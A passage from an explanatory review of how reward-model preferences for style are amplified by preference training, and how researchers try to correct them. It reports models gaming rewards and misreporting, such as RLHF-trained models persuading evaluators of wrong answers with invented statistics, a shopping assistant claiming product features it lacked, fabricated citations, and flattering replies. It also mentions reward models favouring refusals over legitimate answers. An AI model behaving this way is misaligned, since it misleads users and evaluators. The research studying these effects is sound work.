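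The right ranking also depends on whether the question has a definite answer. All of Fein and colleagues' questions do, which is why their ranking puts a correct, unhedged answer first. If the bridge's surviving records are ambiguous, the hedge is part of the correct answer, and an unhedged date overstates what is known. The scholarly hedged answer should then score highest, but a reward model that always takes points off for hedging could still score the unhedged one higher.

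## What models learn from rewards that favour style

The reward models and judges in the preceding tests scored finished answers. Training updates a policy many times on such scores, so a slight preference for style in the reward can become a strong tendency in the policy. The strength of that tendency depends on how strongly training optimises for the reward and on whether the policy could get as much reward by answering correctly.

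### How a small lead grows

Preference training usually limits how far the policy drifts from the model it started as. It maximises

(average reward) − β × (drift from the starting model),

where β sets the price of drifting. Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution. The ideal policy produces answer y with probability

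π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a comparison of two kinds of answer with different rewards, Z cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose a model starts out giving plain, correct answers 60% of the time and assertive, wrong ones 40% of the time, and a reward model scores the wrong ones slightly higher, by 0.5 points. With β = 0.25, the odds of a wrong answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so 83% of answers end up wrong.

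| β | Factor applied to the odds | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% |

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the size of a reward gap means little on its own.

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. In the example, it selects a wrong answer whenever at least one of the N is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6^N, or 87% for four answers. A gap of 0.01 points would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores.

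The example exaggerates the danger in one way, since it has no answers that are both assertive and correct. A reward model like the one imagined earlier, which adds 1.0 point for correctness and 1.5 for an authoritative style, would produce the same 0.5-point gap, but it would give an assertive correct answer 2.5 points. If just 5% of the starting answers are assertive and correct, 55% are plain and correct, and 40% are assertive and wrong, training with β = 0.25 makes 85% of answers assertive and correct and only about 12% wrong. Rewarding style therefore does the most harm on questions where the policy has no correct answer to put into that style.

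*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general rule for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference training based on people's judgements. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the difference in averages.

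The proof covers any behaviour, but the experiments concern agreement with a user's mistake. For each question, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

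### Persuasion when nobody can check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. Both models are now old and were small even then. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

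Three versions of the experiment used different rewards. One used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. Another used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The third rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the researchers wanted to imitate how people check code.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training (%) | Wrong answers approved after training (%) |
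|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Accuracy barely improved in any version. The starting model also invented evidence, but people found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The model trained to write code produced programs that were harder to read, so people relied on simple tests that the programs could pass.

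In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training. In an assessment using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the story. When they repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

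They then supplied the full stories to both models, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used Llama 3.1 but kept the stories shortened as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They tested only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the study with people.

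The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the reward model, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy. The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more persuasive, but the policy usually had no way to be right, and the formula also predicts the most harm in that situation.

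*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar situation, in which an AI shopping assistant had information about products but users could see only the prices, so they couldn't check what it said. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. The researchers used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested each model before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

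The rate at which Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the feature a user wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the product lacked it. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model had not become much worse at identifying the facts, but that its claims depended less on them.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also looked for four kinds of misleading language. The table shows the percentage-point increase in each after training, for the shopping test, a test with 100 kinds of AI assistant, and political questions.

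| Kind of language | Shopping | Assistants | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words ("studies suggest", "some cases") | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| True but misleading statements | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Weasel words became more common after preference training, which suggests that the training doesn't simply remove hedges. A phrase such as "many experts say" is vague, but it also makes a claim sound as if experts support it. After training, true but misleading statements harmed shoppers' decisions the most, while weasel words had no clear effect. These labels are rough, because people asked to apply them agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, although the judge matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time.

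### Invented details and invented sources

A reward model may favour made-up evidence before any policy has learned to produce it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose features that might raise a reward model's scores, add them to answers and measure the change. They tested the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. For questions about plausible events that never happened, the search suggested that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with brief quotations attributed to a named official.

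The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they had three language models rewrite answers to include specific false details that were "not overtly wrong". The reward model scored the versions with invented details 2.52 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size gives an answer a 93% chance of being preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the versions with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

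This result covers one reward model and one kind of question. The same search found that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words, so not all of its biases concern expertise. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewarding invented details helps explain why trained models become more convincing, but they did not train a model to test this.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about law, medicine and science to test policies at successive stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct source, so any citation given for them was false. The table shows the average number of citations per answer in three open model families.

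| Stage of training | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After example answers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| After preference training | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final model | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Preference training raised the number of citations by at least half. But the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose mostly earlier, when the models learned from example answers, and then levelled off. So rewards can't be the main reason these models fabricate or misuse citations, though they may have strengthened the habit.

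Naboulsi found that asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with an academic citation from 34% to 74% in models trained further after pretraining. In models with only pretraining, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though these models rarely cited anything. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect on the further-trained models, so length doesn't explain the whole increase. Naboulsi built a simple scorer that looked only at the surface features of citations. It gave the further-trained models' answers the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model might invent sources because the user asked for some.

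### A length penalty with a side effect

A model trained with a biased reward model doesn't always pick up the bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with the same Skywork reward model that scored unhedged answers higher in Fein and colleagues' tests. After 600 steps of ordinary training, its stated confidence and accuracy were about the same as at the start.

Lamparth and colleagues then tried to discourage long answers by subtracting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. They argue that when a penalty blocks one way of earning reward, training strengthens the others.

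The penalty may also have directly discouraged the model from expressing doubt, because a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points at the higher penalty. Shorter answers leave the model less room to work something out, too. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured only length would have considered the change a success.

### Chatty and warm styles

Raters don't necessarily push models towards an authoritative register. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The ranking belonged to a different, experimental version tuned for conversation. In more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, this version often wrote long, enthusiastic answers with many emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The released version later ranked about 32nd.

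LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone were an important factor in the high ranking. The two versions may have differed in other ways too. The episode is good evidence that tuning a model to voters' tastes can greatly improve its rank, but it doesn't show that the tuning made the model less accurate.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study, reports that language models can climb Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards by using lists, links, bold type and emoji. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias, which best-of-N and preference training then exploited.

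A friendly manner can also come with lower accuracy. Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more errors and were more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user mentioned feeling sad. In the study's 2025 preprint, similar training to make models sound cold did not cause the same loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors.

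The models learned warmth from example answers, without a reward model. A change of manner can therefore affect accuracy even when no reward favours mistakes, perhaps because warm people in the training text often soften unwelcome truths. All five models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a casual or friendly register is a safe alternative to an authoritative one.

### Where a formal default might come from

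Chatbots often answer a plain question in tidy, fairly formal prose, even when nothing in the question calls for it. When a prompt doesn't state a register, the answer still has one, and it may not be neutral. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, all five models leaned towards richer countries, relative to their own averages, when they had no writing task, and towards poorer countries when writing a video script. The bare question thus produced choices near one end of each model's range. These results concern the models' choices and not how formal their sentences were, but they are a reason not to treat a model's default as the absence of a style.

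Experiments have shown that reward models favour some styles and that training can make policies adopt what a reward favours. The claim that a preference for formality caused today's formal default is an inference from these results, though some evidence supports it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured a skew towards jargon of 47.5% in reward models, compared with 20.9% in people. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers to identify polished or prestigious language as a possible bias in one older reward model.

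Other causes could produce the same default. Pretraining text includes a lot of edited prose, the people who write example answers may write formally, and developers may ask for a professional tone. The Llama 4 episode even suggests that voters' tastes can make a model less formal. Naboulsi's results on citations show that someone who saw only the finished model could easily mistake a habit learned from example answers for one learned from rewards.

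To find out when formality appears, researchers could ask the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 versions from each training stage the same plain questions and measure how formal the answers are. If the models are as formal after learning from example answers as they are at the end, preference training did not create the formal default. If formality rises during preference training, researchers could then train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they score formal wording. A difference in formality between the copies would show that such a reward can produce the default, and measuring the rewards developers use would show whether it did.

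## Ways to train and judge for accuracy apart from register

A score for accuracy should stay the same when only an answer's wording changes, and should change when the facts do. For the question about the capital of France, an ideal score r would satisfy

r(Paris, plain) = r(Paris, formal) > r(London, plain) = r(London, formal).

The equalities alone are not enough, because a reward model that scored every answer zero would satisfy them. Ranking right answers above wrong ones written in the same style is not enough either, because many biased reward models already do this.

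A reward for overall helpfulness should take some account of style. A clear explanation is more useful than a confusing one with the same facts, and a hedge changes what an answer claims, so an honest "probably" should affect its score. One way to do this is to make style worth fewer points than correctness. If correctness adds 1 point and clarity at most 0.5, the clearest wrong answer still scores below the most confusing right one.

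### Changing the training data

Reward models learn to favour style partly because style predicts the preferred answer in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the preference data for an earlier generation of Skywork reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list or similar structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

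To try to break the link between jargon and preferred answers, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon, had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. In their example, a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". They made similar pairs for vagueness, length, lists and flattery, then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones.

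To measure the effect of the extra training, the researchers compared the reward models' choices with those of people who saw the same pairs of answers. Disagreement over jargon, which had affected more than half of the pairs, fell by 17.1 percentage points, and disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points. Scores on a general benchmark barely changed. But disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people liked lists about as much as the reward models had before the training.

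These pairs are only part of a style-swapped dataset. The added jargon is always in the rejected answer, so a reward model can fit the new pairs by penalising all jargon. To learn the equalities above, it would also need pairs where the better answer has the jargon, and pairs labelled "tie" that differ only in jargon.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, include ties. In their method, an LLM lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to content. To make ties, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in style between them should earn nothing. If the scores differ by d, a tie adds

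L = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

to the training loss. This is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when one answer leads by 2 points.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also tested it on a benchmark that paraphrases answers or adds clutter to them in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The method did better than the alternatives on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on the original answers.

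A more direct way to make ties is to pair an answer with a paraphrase of it. Srivastava and colleagues tried this, but other kinds of tie worked better. They also warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Using an unrelated question avoids that problem, but a reward model might learn to ignore style in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

### Reweighting the training data

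Developers can also keep the existing training pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues did this in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model in the ordinary way, then sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters. If the versions that fit a certain training pair better also did better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should raise hard accuracy. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 pairs, aiming for better results on hard comparisons and worse ones on easy comparisons, where style had been helping. They then trained a new reward model with these weights, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights.

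Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The effect was clearest on the chat questions.

| Chat questions | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| After reweighting | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons disappeared, but the reward model had not learned to ignore style. If it had, its accuracy on both would have been close to the 74.3% it achieved when the styles matched. Differences in style still led it to wrong choices, about equally often in each direction.

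The new weights also lowered accuracy on easy comparisons for safety questions that a model ought to answer, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right response to such a question is often long and the wrong one a short refusal, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length may score the refusal higher. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs. They then set separate targets for each subject, which kept 10.2 points of the improvement on hard comparisons and reduced the loss on easy ones to 5.6 points. However, accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version.

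RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. The weights seem to reflect something about the data, because they also reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma 2 models without being recalculated. They worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a more direct way to find training pairs that depend on style. It shortens the preferred answer or removes its formatting, measures how sensitive the pair is to the edit, and adjusts the pair's weight accordingly. To catch edits that change the content, it rejects any edited answer that shares too few words with the original and, for some subjects, any that changes the numbers. The shared-word check would be hard to use for edits that change formality, because changing the register replaces many words.

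### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers edit the reward model's internal calculations instead. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues ran hedged and flat versions of the same answers through each model, averaged h for each group, and subtracted the flat average from the hedged one. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference of means is the hedging direction, p. They then replaced h with

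h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction and α sets how much of that to remove. Suppose a hedge moves h by 2 units along p, and each unit lowers the score by 1.5 points. The hedge costs 3 points at α = 0 (no edit), 1.5 points at α = 0.5, and nothing at α = 1.

With α = 1, the edit reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Every model then scored the unhedged version higher when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when it had not. This suggests that the models had some information about their own uncertainty, but that a general penalty for hedging had outweighed it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

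Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for the stated confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", then recalculated the correlation between each model's preferred label and its accuracy.

| Reward model | Correlation before | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B version | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
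| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B version | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Removing the directions completely doubled the correlation in one model and cut it by more than half in the other two. In the Llama models, the directions evidently contained information about accuracy as well as bias, so a developer would have to tune α for each model. The method failed for flattery, where Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without reducing agreement with correct users or causing other problems.

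*BiasReducer* automates the choice of what to remove. It edits only w, the list of weights that turns h into a score, using

w′ = w − λ [(w·C) / (C·C)] C,

where C is the direction in which h changes with a feature, such as length, confidence or hedging, and λ sets the strength of the edit. For each feature, the researchers picked the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy too far on ordinary preference pairs. Given a new dataset, the method selects the features that most affect the scores there, without needing to know which answers are better.

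This raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, from 32.8% to 50.8% on votes in which people had rejected the longer or more formatted answer, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. It beat two methods that retrained the reward model. But in all three tests the worse answer generally has the more impressive style, so a reward model that penalised these features would also score higher.

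The researchers also trained two small policies with an edited reward model. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 under the original reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, rated them slightly higher. The judge rated quality, so the ratings don't show whether the answers were more accurate.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* adjusts individual neurons in a reward model as it scores answers. The researchers ran 500 examples through the model and found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. Whenever the model scored a new answer, they set those neurons, less than 2% of the network, to their median values so that they could not respond to differences between answers. This mostly avoided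 harming accuracy on easy comparisons but otherwise had little effect. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 1.9 points in one reward model and fell by 0.8 in the other.

### Taking style out of rankings

Public leaderboards face the same problem with human votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, addressed it by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

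P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style).

The regression estimates every model's strength and the value of style, γ, from all the votes together. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in the formula. If A's answers are always one unit longer and γ is 0.5, then A's strength is 0.09 lower than B's, and the formula predicts that A would win about 48% of votes between answers of equal length. The regression can't estimate γ from the votes between A and B alone, because the length difference is always the same, so it needs other comparisons in which the difference varies.

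Controlling for length and Markdown changed the Arena ranking. Arena's *sentiment control* describes the operators' later addition of controls for the number of emoji and the positivity of the tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. The report finds strong preferences for longer and more formatted answers.

The controls adjust only for features that researchers have measured, so unmeasured ones, such as confident wording that impresses voters, still count towards a model's strength. Controlling for length can also remove too much, since long answers may win partly because they contain more useful information. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go with better answers. Researchers could add formality to the regression if they had a good automatic measure of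 it, but the resulting ranking would still measure preference rather than accuracy.

### Checking the claims themselves

A reward can also depend on whether an answer's claims are true. A common method has a language model split the answer into short factual claims and check each against a trusted source. The reward can then be the share of claims that the source supports. Splitting the answer removes much of the register before the model checks the claims, because "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" and "Yeah, France's capital is London" both become the claim that London is the capital of France.

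*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) used this kind of check to decide which of a model's own answers to prefer in training. The resulting model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2 7B Chat, which is now an old model.

If the reward is the percentage of claims that are correct, the policy may learn to say little, because an answer with one obvious fact scores 100% while a thorough answer with nine correct claims out of ten scores 90%. The reward could instead add 1 point for each supported claim and subtract k points for each unsupported one. Including a claim with probability q of being right then earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the policy should include a claim only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The policy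 can still earn points for trivial facts, so the reward also has to depend on whether the claims answer the question.

Splitting an answer can drop hedges, turning "may cause" into "causes". The checker is usually a language model too, and the register of the sources it reads could mislead it. A search for bixonimania would have returned only texts that treated the disease as real.

Peng and colleagues use retrieved facts to detect false passages in MisBench. Their method, Reconstruct to Discriminate, identifies the main people, places or things in a passage, gathers information about them from external sources, and writes an evidence text for a model to compare with the passage. Outside evidence is useful because models detect errors less well when they don't know the relevant fact. Llama 3 70B, for example, detected false passages about simple facts 10 percentage points less often when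 it didn't know the facts.

The method raised the detection rate by 6.0% for Qwen2.5 14B and by 20.6% for Gemma 2 9B, both older models. This rate counts only false passages, so a model that called every passage false would score 100%. The benchmark's facts come from Wikidata and similar structured sources, and evidence for such facts is easier to find than evidence for a new medical claim or a disputed historical event.

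### Rewards for calibration

When nobody can be sure of an answer, the reward can encourage the policy to state its uncertainty accurately. The usual tool is the Brier penalty,

(c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider a model that is right 60% of the time:

- If it always claims 95% confidence, it loses 0.05² = 0.0025 when right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when wrong. The average is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36.
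- If it always claims 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

More generally, if the model is right with probability q and states confidence c, its average loss is q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = q, so the model has the lowest average loss when it states its confidence honestly.

The penalty has a loophole if used alone, because a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, claim 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a reward for correctness:

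reward = y − (c − y)².

If a calibrated model's answer has probability q of being right, its average reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The average reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training for correctness made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without lowering accuracy.

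Unlike Leng and colleagues' remedies, the Brier penalty ties confidence to the truth and doesn't encourage extreme numbers, but it requires questions with known answers. It also applies only to the number the model states, not its prose. The model could write like an encyclopedia and add "confidence: 60%" at the end, which would still mislead a reader who trusts the prose more than the number. To prevent this, developers would have to train the wording to match the number, or have a judge estimate the confidence c from the wording.

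### Corrections that go too far

Developers can overcorrect for length. In Fein and colleagues' test, some newer reward models more often favoured short, wrong maths solutions over padded but correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models also gave much lower scores to longer maths answers, though the longer answers in that study may also have been worse in other ways.

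Corrections can behave quite differently on RM-Bench. The inference-time study tested the table's two length corrections on FsfairX, a 2024 reward model. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, and the other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect.

| Correction | Easy, before → after (%) | Hard, before → after (%) | Overall, before → after (%) |
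|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, simpler target | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Reweighting, targets by subject | 87.6 → 82.0 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 66.9 → 68.6 |
| Fixed length penalty | 88.4 → 82.4 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Estimated length effect | 88.4 → 59.6 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Neurons set to medians | 88.4 → 89.0 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 30 points, more than any other correction here. But overall accuracy stayed the same, and the reward model was now 20 points more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so the correction had largely replaced a bias towards long, formatted answers with a bias against them.

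Removing a direction from a reward model can correct a bias either for or against a feature, and researchers don't need to know in advance which bias the model has. Fein and colleagues' length edit reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa model, which favoured long answers. In the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which penalised padding, the same edit raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

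### One bias in place of another

A correction for a reward bias can pass every test on finished answers and still fail in training. In one such failure, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, the policy exploits other features of style after one has been corrected for. This can happen because these features tend to occur together and are partly informative about quality. Training also leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the test set, so a correction that exactly cancels a bias in the test set may be too weak or too strong for the policy's own answers.

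Lamparth and colleagues prove that test scores alone can't rule this out. In their mathematical example, four policies start from different points but use the same reward model, correction and test set. After training, the correction works cleanly for the first policy, works with a side effect for the second, moves the bias to another feature for the third, and goes too far for the fourth. Every score calculated from the test set is identical for all four, even a score that uses the true quality of each answer. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. They also prove that testing the trained policy's own answers can distinguish the outcomes, as long as researchers measure both true quality and the other relevant features.

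Their main experiment applied a length penalty to a small Llama model. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so the rise may be only part of what went wrong. The model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

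They also retested the method that subtracts an estimated effect of length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all the questions. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four modern reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Pooling can hide this. A request for an essay draws longer answers than a request for a date, and if essays also score higher, the method will penalise the longer of two essays even if the reward model had not favoured it for its length. Best-of-N compares answers to a single question, so it is exposed to this error. With one reward model, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 points after the correction.

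Fein and colleagues' length edit did better in the same setting. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the edit raised average maths accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. It also improved results on general requests for four of the five reward models, but worsened them for the fifth.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it did not measurably do so in their training experiment.

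Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to show it had removed a bias cleanly. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that the quality of the policy's answers improved but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

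### Which methods cover formality

Most of these methods can correct only for features that someone has named in advance, and researchers have usually named features that are easy to count.

| Work | Features it corrected for |
|---|---|
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Jargon, vagueness, length, lists, flattery |
| Wang and colleagues | Length and formatting |
| Fein and colleagues | Length, hedging, stated confidence, position of the answer |
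| *BiasReducer* | Length, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery, emoji |
| The inference-time intervention | Length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, overlap with the question |
| Arena | Length, Markdown, emoji, positive tone |
| Scale AI | Length, Markdown, loading time |

None of these methods corrected for formality as a whole. The fine-tuning against jargon comes closest, but formal prose can use ordinary words, as "Construction concluded in 1420" does. The work on hedging and confidence covers another part of an authoritative register. Srivastava and colleagues' ties don't require a list of features, so they might reduce a bias towards formality that nobody had measured, and their tests with paraphrases give some reason to expect this. Claim checking and calibration rewards don't need such a list either, but their results are overall figures that don't separate formal answers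 from casual ones.

Correcting for formality carries a particular risk of bias substitution, because an answer can sound expert in many ways. If a reward model stops rewarding long words but still rewards precise-looking details, a policy may learn to write plainly and invent a date, a percentage or a named official. A test of formality would show improvement, but the answers would be no more accurate.
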